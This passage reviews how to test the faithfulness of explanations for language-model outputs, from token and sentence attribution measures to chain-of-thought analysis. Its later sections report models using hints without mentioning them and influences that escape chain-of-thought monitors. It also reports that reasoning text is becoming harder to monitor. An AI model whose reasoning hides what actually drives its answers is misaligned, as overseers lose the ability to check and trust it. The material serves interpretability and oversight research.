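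The system still names the wrong source for more than a third of questions. It also always names a source, because every question in the benchmark has one in the visible history. Suppose an agent cancels a booking because it tends to agree with insistent customers, and a written policy happens to allow the cancellation. If asked which policy was behind the action, the system would probably name that one, even though it had no influence on the agent. Liu and colleagues state that their traces describe the visible basis of an action and make no claim about the acting model's internal causes. To find out whether the policy made a difference, an auditor would have to remove it and rerun the agent from that point.

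## Testing an explanation built from larger units

Removing a policy and rerunning an agent tests one claim about one action. Testing a whole explanation takes many removals, because each score is a claim about what the model would do without a particular unit. The same tests can compare explanations that use units of different sizes, as long as each test removes the same amount of text.

### Four measures of faithfulness

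In the earlier hotel example, the model answered "The Linden" with probability 0.953. Sentence 3, about the location, scored 3.4 and sentence 1, about the price, scored 3.0. Sentences 2 and 4, about the roof and the opening year, scored zero.

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model needed the top units:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top units)

With only sentences 2 and 4 left, the probability is 0.012, so the top two sentences have a comprehensiveness of 0.953 − 0.012 = 0.941.

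Sufficiency measures how well the top units support the answer by themselves:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top units only)

Sentences 1 and 3 alone give a probability of 0.943, so the sufficiency is 0.010. Lower values are better here, but some researchers instead report the share of the prediction that remains, for which higher values are better.

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If two sentences state the same deadline and the explanation names only one of them, its sufficiency is nearly perfect but its comprehensiveness is close to zero.

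Both measures depend on how many units count as "top". A perturbation curve avoids this choice by removing the units one at a time, highest score first, and plotting the probability against the share of text removed. Suppose the probability falls to 0.27 without sentence 3, to 0.012 without sentence 1 as well, then to 0.011, and ends at 0.015 with no sentences left. If the sentences are equally long, the area under the curve is

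0.25 × (0.953/2 + 0.27 + 0.012 + 0.011 + 0.015/2) ≈ 0.19.

A smaller area means the ranking put influential sentences first. The areas reported earlier for MExGen and AttriCoT measured the size of the fall instead, so larger was better. Sun notes that later work normalises such areas so that results from different models can be compared.

These measures use only the ranking. To test the sizes of the scores as well, researchers predict the results of ablations that played no part in computing them. The hotel surrogate came from subsets with an even number of sentences, so subsets with an odd number are new to it. The measured values are again invented:

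| Sentences left | Predicted log-odds | Measured log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | −3.9 | −4.5 |

One common summary is

R² = 1 − Σ (measured − predicted)² / Σ (measured − average measured)²,

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Here it is 1 − 0.45/26.2, or about 0.98. The rank correlation is exactly 1, since the predictions put the four subsets in the right order. Doubling every score would leave that order unchanged but make the predictions much worse, and only R² would reveal it.

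Two explanations whose units differ in size need to be tested on the same ablations. Removing whole sentences works for both a token explanation and a sentence explanation, because one can add up the token scores within each sentence. But this favors the sentence explanation, whose scores came from the same kind of removal.

### Matching the amount of text

Suppose a film review has ten sentences of 20 tokens each, and a classifier gives it a 0.90 probability of being positive. These invented results compare a token explanation with a sentence explanation:

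| Text removed | Tokens removed | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top three tokens | 3 | 0.20 |
| Top three sentences | 60 | 0.60 |
| Top 60 tokens | 60 | 0.80 |
| Three random sentences | 60 | 0.25 |
| 60 random tokens | 60 | 0.50 |

Removing the top three units from each explanation makes the sentence explanation look three times as good as the token explanation, but the three sentences contain 20 times as much text as the three tokens. When 60 tokens are removed in both tests, the token explanation does better.

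*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) gives span and token explanations the same token budget. It counts the distinct tokens in the top-ranked spans, then takes the same number of top-ranked single tokens. The token explanation therefore has to fill the budget with weaker tokens, and the method doesn't test budgets smaller than a span. Another option is to fix the budget in advance and cut off any sentence that exceeds it, but this can remove the part of the sentence that mattered. Reporting results at several budgets makes it easier to see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of budget.

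*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods also differ in the scale and density of their scores, which can affect the test too.

### Why random units are the right baseline

Removing any third of a text will change most models' predictions. In the example above, removing even random tokens lowered the probability by 0.50. An explanation should get credit only for the drop beyond what random removal causes. That is 0.30 for the token explanation and 0.35 for the sentence explanation, so their order reverses again.

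The random units need to match the explanation in shape as well as size. Removing sixty scattered tokens breaks nearly every sentence of the review, while removing three whole sentences leaves the other seven intact. If the baseline for sentences consisted of scattered tokens, the sentence explanation would beat it by only 0.10, and most of the difference would come from grammar. The token explanation removes more of the evidence for a given budget, but with the right baselines, the sentence explanation beats random sentences by slightly more than the token explanation beats random tokens.

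Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, change the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction remains:

retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty)),

where s is the model's score for its original label. In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for positive, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone at 0.72, and an empty text at 0.50. The retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The share of these sets that the explanation beats is its win rate, so beating 46 gives a win rate of 92%.

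A result of 92% on one text is modest evidence of faithfulness, though Basu and Chakraborty describe it as strong faithfulness. Their formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10. Averages over the 500 texts in each of their experiments are more reliable.

They tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. When they deleted the remaining tokens, 18 of the 56 combinations had win rates below 50%, which means that random tokens usually preserved more of the prediction than the selected ones. Nine of these win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the published margins of error are about 2 to 6 points, so some may be no different from chance. Others were clearly below chance, such as 29.5% for GPT-2's gradient scores on a set of inference questions. In several film reviews, the gradient method selected "a"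 and ignored the adjectives.

Random baselines also change conclusions about reasoning steps. Basu and Chakraborty compared their win rates with the raw scores of ERASER, a 2020 benchmark that made comprehensiveness and sufficiency standard measures. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 combinations of model, task and measure, and in 49 of those 53 only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%.

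### Deletion, masking and replacement

The result of a test also depends on how it removes text. Deletion shortens the text and joins words that were far apart. Masking keeps the positions but inserts markers that the model may not be able to handle. Replacement keeps the length, but the new words have their own meanings. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) instead sets the tokens' embeddings to zero.

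Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with replacement that used tokens from other texts in the dataset and avoided words that suggest a label. Replacement turned the film example into "gorgeous a seductive an". Retention fell from 0.79 to 0.39 and the win rate from 92% to 68%, although the explanation was the same.

The change can reverse the ranking of two methods:

| Model and task | Test | Attention | Gradient |
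|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference questions | Deletion | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2, inference questions | Replacement | 42.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | Masking | 12.9% | 22.0% |

The GPT-2 comparison used only 100 examples. Basu and Chakraborty don't recommend masking for models of this type because, they say, it makes them produce degenerate output. Deletion usually gave the higher win rates on short texts, but replacement did so for most models on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves so little of it intact.

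The paper presents replacement as closer to the model's normal input, but replacement can produce text like "gorgeous a seductive an", which isn't normal English either. Neither test can therefore be used to correct the other, and the paper's advice to report both is sensible. Attention scores for Qwen 2.5 on the inference questions had win rates of 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement, and the agreement between them is stronger evidence than either figure alone. The choice of test should matter less for whole sentences, since deleting them leaves grammatical text, but the comparison covered only tokens.

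### Stability in *More Than Words*

The early case for sentence-level explanations relied partly on robustness. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) had proposed two tests. The first is to train the same classifier twice from different random starting values and compare the explanations, which should be similar. The second is to compare the explanations for a trained classifier with those for one whose parameters are random, which should differ.

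In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues applied both tests to tokens and sentences. They used four classifiers related to BERT and three datasets: film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. For each text, they took the top 25% of units from each explanation and divided the number of shared units by the number that appeared in at least one of the two sets. For BERT on film reviews, with SHAP as the explanation method, the two trained classifiers had identical top sentences in 53% of cases and never had identical top tokens. The trained and random classifiers shared no top sentences in 49% of cases and no top tokens in 8%.

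Part of this difference arises because a review has far fewer sentences than tokens. A film review has about ten sentences, so the top 25% is two or three of them. Two random choices of two sentences out of ten would have none in common 62% of the time, and two random choices of three would have none in common 29% of the time. With more than 200 tokens, two random choices of a quarter of them will almost always overlap. Total agreement and total disagreement are therefore both much more likely with sentences.

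The results by dataset fit this explanation. Sentences gave more similar explanations for the two trained classifiers in all eight combinations with film reviews (ten sentences on average) and medical abstracts (eight), but less similar ones in all four combinations with Wikipedia articles (117). Correcting the overlap for chance would show how much of the advantage remains. The test's premise is also debatable, because two classifiers that give the same answers might rely on different words.

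The evidence that sentences make SHAP more repeatable is stronger. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text and model, and the median overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. When they instead summed SHAP's token scores within each sentence, the overlap was lower than for tokens in 8 of 12 combinations. The gain therefore came mostly from having SHAP remove whole sentences, not from combining token scores into sentence scores.

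The sentence explanations were more stable but less efficient. Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens or sentences until the classifier changed its label, and measured the share of tokens removed. For BERT on film reviews, they had to remove 15% of the text when removing single tokens and 61% when removing whole sentences. Removing single tokens changed the label with less text removed in all 12 combinations. In their example, words that supported the label were scattered over the whole review, so the label did not change until most of the sentences were removed.

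The test counts tokens in both cases, so the budgets match. But it has no random baseline, so the difference may arise partly because removing scattered tokens damages the text more. Comparing two kinds of sentence score avoids this problem. Removing sentences in the order of SHAP's direct sentence scores changed the label with less text than removing them by summed token scores, again in all 12 combinations. This supports the earlier advice to ablate whole sentences where possible.

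### Tokens, token pairs and spans at the same budget

Sun and colleagues compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans, with each pair linking two parts of the input. Their tasks were SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and FEVER, where it judges whether evidence supports a claim. They fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, BART, and scored each kind of unit with Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients, for 12 combinations of task, model and scoring method. Sun's 2026 thesis reprints the study, so it doesn't add an independent test.

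When the researchers masked the highest-scoring text, masking single tokens changed the model's label most often in 7 of the 12 combinations, token pairs in 5, and span pairs in none. When they kept only the highest-scoring text, span pairs preserved the label best in 7 combinations and single tokens in 3. The paper's main definition and its appendix contradict each other on whether a higher score on this second test, called sufficiency, is better, so the detailed charts are easy to misread. On FEVER, token pairs and span pairs did little or no better than random text of the same size.

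The way spans are built helps explain their results. A span such as "the most populous county in the USA" includes words that contribute little by themselves, and these use up the deletion budget. When only the span remains, the same words help the model interpret it. The grouping algorithm also affects the results. Sun and colleagues scored each pair of spans by averaging the scores of its token pairs, which can hide one decisive link.

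Spans agreed better than tokens with the passages that people had marked as important, but the random baseline weakens this finding. On FEVER with BERT, the three span methods scored 67% to 72% for token-level agreement, and the three token methods scored 57% to 61%. Random span pairs scored 67.5%, so most of the advantage came from highlighting spans, regardless of what the model had relied on. The human annotations for FEVER also marked pairs of passages, which favors explanations made of span pairs.

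Agreement with people seems to be weak evidence of faithfulness. In three models, Basu and Chakraborty found correlations below 0.04 between their win rates and the overlap with human highlights, though their sample was too small to reliably detect a correlation below about 0.14.

### Tests with human readers

Few studies have tested whether people do better with larger units. Zafar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 50 film reviews or to label 50 Wikipedia articles as neutral or promotional. One group saw plain text, and the other groups saw the top 10% highlighted as tokens or as sentences. The researchers cut off long sentences to keep the highlighted amount the same.

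| Highlighting | Film reviews: correct labels | Wikipedia: correct labels | Wikipedia: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 38 minutes |
| Tokens | 80% | 61% | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 34 minutes |

For accuracy, Zafar and colleagues' tests don't support their conclusion that sentences are significantly better than tokens. The differences had p-values of 0.03 and 0.10, both above their corrected threshold of 0.017. Judging by the number of labels, each group had only 12 to 15 people, and 50 labels from one person aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Completion times varied widely, with standard deviations of 19 to 27 minutes for the Wikipedia task. On film reviews, people did best without any highlighting.

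The task also measured whether people found the correct label, not whether they understood the classifier. To test understanding, Sun and colleagues used a second model in place of people and trained it to predict the classifier's labels from text with the explanation marked in it. Span pairs helped this second model most in 9 of 12 combinations, by up to 7.9 points on a 100-point accuracy score. The approach comes from *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), whose experiment with 30 crowdworkers found no definite benefit from explanations for predicting a classifier's output. Better predictions by a model are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people.

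*Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) reports a small result that favours larger units. One author's ratings of 30 examples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the model's word scores and 0.66 with its phrase scores. The paper draws no conclusion from this difference because the phrases were hard to label.

Readers who want to check an answer may need more context than a single sentence. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) compared citations of different sizes in four models, keeping the amount of cited text equal. Citation quality was lowest for single sentences and highest for paragraphs, and requiring fine-grained citations lowered quality by a median of 40%. The study measured whether the cited text supports the claim, not whether it influenced the model.

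### Choosing a unit for a particular output

The best unit size depends partly on how the evidence is distributed. If one word decides the answer, a token explanation can identify it by highlighting one token, while a sentence explanation highlights perhaps 20 and leaves the reader to find the word. If the answer depends on a condition expressed in a whole clause, a few highlighted words may not be enough for the model to give the same answer or for a reader to make sense of them.

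The effect of unit size depends on the model. In a preliminary test on 50 GSM8K problems, Basu and Chakraborty measured how necessary the reasoning text was, on a scale from 0 to 1. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the result was 0.13 when they removed tokens and 0.80 when they removed steps. For Qwen3-0.6B, it was 0.48 for tokens and 0.08 for steps. In Tokengeist, Tang and colleagues found that the effect also varied with the scoring method.

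Removing the words of the highest-scoring sentences one at a time can show whether a sentence is too coarse a unit for explaining a particular output. Suppose removing a sentence lowers the probability of an answer by 0.50. If removing only the word "unless" lowers it by 0.48, the explanation should identify that word. If no single word lowers it by more than 0.05, the sentence may be the right unit, or two of its words may be redundant with each other. Removing pairs of words can distinguish these cases, and a 20-word sentence has only 190 pairs.

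## Whether the text of a step shows what the step does

Larger units are attractive mainly because a reader can understand a high-scored sentence in a way that nobody can understand a high-scored comma. But a sentence's apparent meaning can also mislead. A reader who sees "Let me check the discount again" is likely to conclude that the model checked something and that its answer depended on the result. Sorting sentences into planning, calculation and self-checking encourages the same kind of conclusion.

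*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that researchers treated written-out reasoning as a way to interpret the model in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used it. The share was higher for medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), although these samples are small.

### Two self-checks with different effects

Du and colleagues give an example from a trace on a competition geometry problem. The model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." Later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The first step had no effect on the chance that the model would reach its final, correct answer. The second raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%, because it led the model to find a sign error in the position of one point.

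The second step specifies what to check, so the two steps are slightly less alike than Du and colleagues suggest. But to see why that check mattered, a reader would have to redo the geometry and find that point A was in the wrong place.

To find such steps in thousands of traces, Du and colleagues use the method described earlier, which looks for jumps between stretches where the chance of the outcome stays level. Detecting a 10-point change by comparing two neighbouring points would take about 392 rollouts at each, and they drew only 50. They choose the division into stretches that minimises

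−Σ [ K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p) ] + λ · (number of jumps), summed over the stretches,

where N is the number of rollouts in a stretch, K is the number that reach the chosen outcome, and p is K/N. Suppose the chance is 52% over ten steps and 94% over the next ten, with 500 rollouts in each stretch. Splitting the trace between them lowers the first term by about 124. The penalty λ is 6 for most of the datasets, so the method keeps the split. If the chances were 50% and 52%, splitting would lower the first term by only 0.2, and the method would treat all 20 steps as one level stretch.

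A step counts as consequential only if the data also show that the jump occurred at that exact step. Of 17,310 jumps, 7,563 met both this condition and the 10-point threshold. About 2,500 others were large enough, but Du and colleagues could not tie them to a single step. When they simulated a steady rise over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time. Between 4% and 13% of the real traces showed signs of such gradual rises.

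### Whether a reader can find the steps that matter

Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge the advantage of each step from its text. They also trained versions of the same models as critics, using examples from five mathematics datasets. They tested the judges and the critics on unused problems from these datasets and on AMC 23, a competition set not used to train the critics.

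Only about 2% of steps in the test data were consequential, so a judge that flagged nothing would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore measure precision, the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall, the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are consequential. A judge that flags 40 steps, including 10 of those 20, has a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall for all possible numbers of flags. It is 1 if the judge ranks every consequential step above all the others, and about 0.02 if the ranking is random.

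The labels come from noisy estimates, so not even a perfect judge could score 1. To estimate the highest realistic score, the noise ceiling, Du and colleagues used half of the rollouts to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored nine times below this ceiling on the familiar datasets and six times below it on AMC 23. The critics did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer:

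| Final answer | Area, critics | Area, noise ceiling | Precision in top 0.5% of steps, critics | Precision in top 0.5%, noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–16% | 72% |

If a reader could inspect only five steps out of 1,000, the five that a critic ranked highest would include about three consequential steps in incorrect traces but usually none or one in correct traces. The critic does better on incorrect traces partly because the consequential step there is often the statement of the final answer, which is easy to spot.

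Du and colleagues suggest that the text of correct traces contains little usable information about which steps matter. The text and the model that wrote it together contain this information, since resampling computes a step's importance from them alone. But the information is hard to recover by reading, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written. Training a critic from the model that wrote the traces doesn't solve the problem either, since the smallest critic was trained this way and did about as well as the largest.

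These tests used language models as readers and covered only mathematics. They don't show how well an expert would do if given time to check the calculations.

### A cue that settles the answer in advance

A common way to test a reasoning trace is to add a hint to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says that in a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The test rests on the assumption that a trace that mentions the hint is a better explanation than one that doesn't.

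Du and colleagues examined what the steps did in such traces. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 personal anecdotes in which most readers thought the writer had behaved wrongly, and asked for its verdict. The model sided with the writer 37% of the time without a cue and 95% of the time with a cue suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong. With the cue, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In one of these responses, the chance of the final answer was close to 100% throughout, so no step had a measurable effect on the outcome. Such a trace could pass the usual test by mentioning the cue, even if the sentence that mentioned it had no effect on the answer.

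The reasoning may still have affected the verdict. The cue stayed in the prompt for every rollout, so each rollout could produce fresh reasoning under its influence and reach the same verdict. When the transplant experiments described earlier removed the hint, the text written under its influence still led the model towards the hinted answer. The fall from 58% to 15% shows that the cue made the outcome predictable, but not whether the cue acted directly or through the reasoning.

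### Steps written after the answer is settled

Some reasoning steps come after the model could already have given its final answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when the model's activations reveal the answer well before the text does. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace:

- a probe that reads the model's activations,
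- a forced answer from the model itself,
- a monitor, here the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, that reads only the text and may reply that it doesn't yet indicate an answer.

They divided each trace into 20 parts and measured how fast the accuracy of each method rose:

performativity = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |, averaged over the parts.

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.90 to 0.98 over a trace and the monitor's from 0.20 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.08 and 0.75, so the performativity is 0.67. The second column below replaces the probe with forced answers:

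| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Reasoning was much more performative on MMLU than on GPQA-Diamond because MMLU questions are easier and mostly require recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had given the final answer a probability above 90% from the start.

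The measure can be near zero even when the text reveals less than the activations. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and the monitor's from 0.2 to 0.6, the measure would be zero despite a constant gap of 30 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was still more accurate than the monitor, but both improved at a similar rate.

Boppana and colleagues also examined steps where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation, and concluded that these steps reflect real uncertainty. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, such steps made up 2.0% of all steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. The difference supports a link between these steps and uncertainty, but the model still expressed doubt in some traces where the probe detected none. The timing showed no stable pattern. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow shifts in the probe,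 while GPT-OSS's changes of direction tended to precede them, and the results depended heavily on the size of the time window.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded pᵢ, the model's confidence in its most likely answer after sentence i. The threshold for a guess lies halfway between the confidence without any reasoning, p₀, and the confidence after the full trace, pₙ:

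τ = p₀ + ½ · (pₙ − p₀)

Below the threshold, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has a final guess if the forced answer matches the one after the full trace, and a mid-guess if it doesn't. In the ticket problem, suppose the forced answers are as follows:

| Last sentence before the forced answer | Answer | Confidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.40 | No guess |
| "The total is 50." | 50 | 0.75 | Mid-guess |
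| "Wait, there is a 10% discount." | 50 | 0.50 | No guess |
| "50 × 0.9 = 45." | 45 | 0.95 | Final guess |
| "Let me check that again." | 45 | 0.96 | Final guess |

The threshold is 0.40 + ½ · 0.56 = 0.68. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, which here is the calculation (0.45). Like other measures based on forced answers, this one does not credit the reminder about the discount for prompting the calculation.

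Scalena and colleagues studied three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rise at the boundary was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest rise. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the trace in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the dataset, but after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4 26B. They conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The two findings are compatible because Scalena and colleagues discarded traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the easy questions on which reasoning looks most performative.

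They call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer 72% of the time for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

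The comparison favours their conclusion, because they cut off the rest of the trace when changing the earlier numbers but left the beginning intact when changing the later ones. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the text after the boundary can influence the answer.

"Epiphenomenal" is also a misleading word for a check that confirms the answer. If the model rechecks 45 and finds no mistake, the answer stays the same and the check falls after the boundary. If the check had found a mistake and changed the answer, the boundary would usually have fallen later, and the check would have counted as meaningful reasoning. The steps after the boundary are therefore mostly those that had nothing to correct. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that these steps are useless.

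Stopping a model's reasoning early measures how much the later steps add to accuracy on average. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect the final guess and stopped GPT-OSS-20B once the probe detected it at five sentences in a row. On MATH-500, this saved 26% of the reasoning tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Stopping at the first detection saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy.

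### Reasoning text as stored state

If the wording of a step is a poor guide to what the step does, we need another way to describe its function. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose in *State over Tokens* that reasoning tokens are best understood as stored state, the information that one stage of a computation leaves for the next. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write whatever helps with the next round, which need not be an account of the thinking so far.

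Similarly, only the growing text passes from one round of the model's computation to the next. Models store some earlier calculations to save time, but they could recompute them all from the tokens.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each one from those before it by multiplying pairs and adding the products:

1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42

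The program needs the earlier numbers to get 42, but few people would call the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it gets 42. The list omits the multiplications, and a different program could produce the same list. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 when reading it back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program would work just as well.

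The example shows that useful intermediate text can be incomplete or written in a private code, but not that language models use such a code. Bachmann and colleagues found that a weak model solved more problems when it continued a trace by another developer's model, which is evidence against a fully private code. Levy and colleagues accept that training on human language may lead models to store information in ways that match the language's ordinary meaning, and they leave the question open.

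The evidence that the text is incomplete is stronger. At every step, the model can recompute what it inferred from the question, even if the trace never mentions it. This would explain how a probe could predict the answer to the "New World Order" question while the text was still going through the options.

Resampling scores are still valid if we view the text as state, since a stored value can have a large effect on the answer. But this view undermines the usual practice of reading a high-scored sentence as an explanation of why it had that effect.

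### When reasoning text is informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that reasoning text can influence an answer without fully accounting for it, and may still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. This is a lower standard than recording every influence. METR compares the text to a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning.

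The rest of a trace can be true even if it omits a hint. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint still counted as faithful by other measures.

According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that most demonstrations of misleading reasoning used tasks the model could do without writing anything down. Following a hint such as "the answer is B" takes very little computation, so the trace can be a justification added afterwards. If a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, they argued, the relevant steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can find them. In experiments where the reasoning was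 demonstrably necessary, they found that monitors worked perfectly or almost perfectly.

Bürger and colleagues show that necessary reasoning can still hide an influence. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses, using cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct one without reasoning. They then removed one fact about the patient at a time and sampled new traces. The smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is

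R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of correct answers with and without the fact. If the model is correct 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, R is 0.10/0.50, or 20%.

In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either as a reason. When Bürger and colleagues inserted each fact only after the reasoning had reached an answer, this produced 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning.

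Bürger and colleagues thus distinguish between needing written reasoning to complete a task and needing to write about a particular factor. A model may need written reasoning to reach a diagnosis without needing to write anything about the patient's sex, because that fact can slightly alter many steps about other things. They expect monitoring to work when the model has to devote many consecutive tokens to the factor, as Emmons and colleagues' tasks probably required. They have not tested this prediction, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. The distinction still helps with choosing what to look for, since a plan with several parts is likely to leave readable traces, while a mild bias for or against an applicant may not.

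Reports from 2026 suggest that reasoning text is becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the news site The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts a further decline as models become more capable. Britain's AI Security Institute reports similar trends from its own testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).
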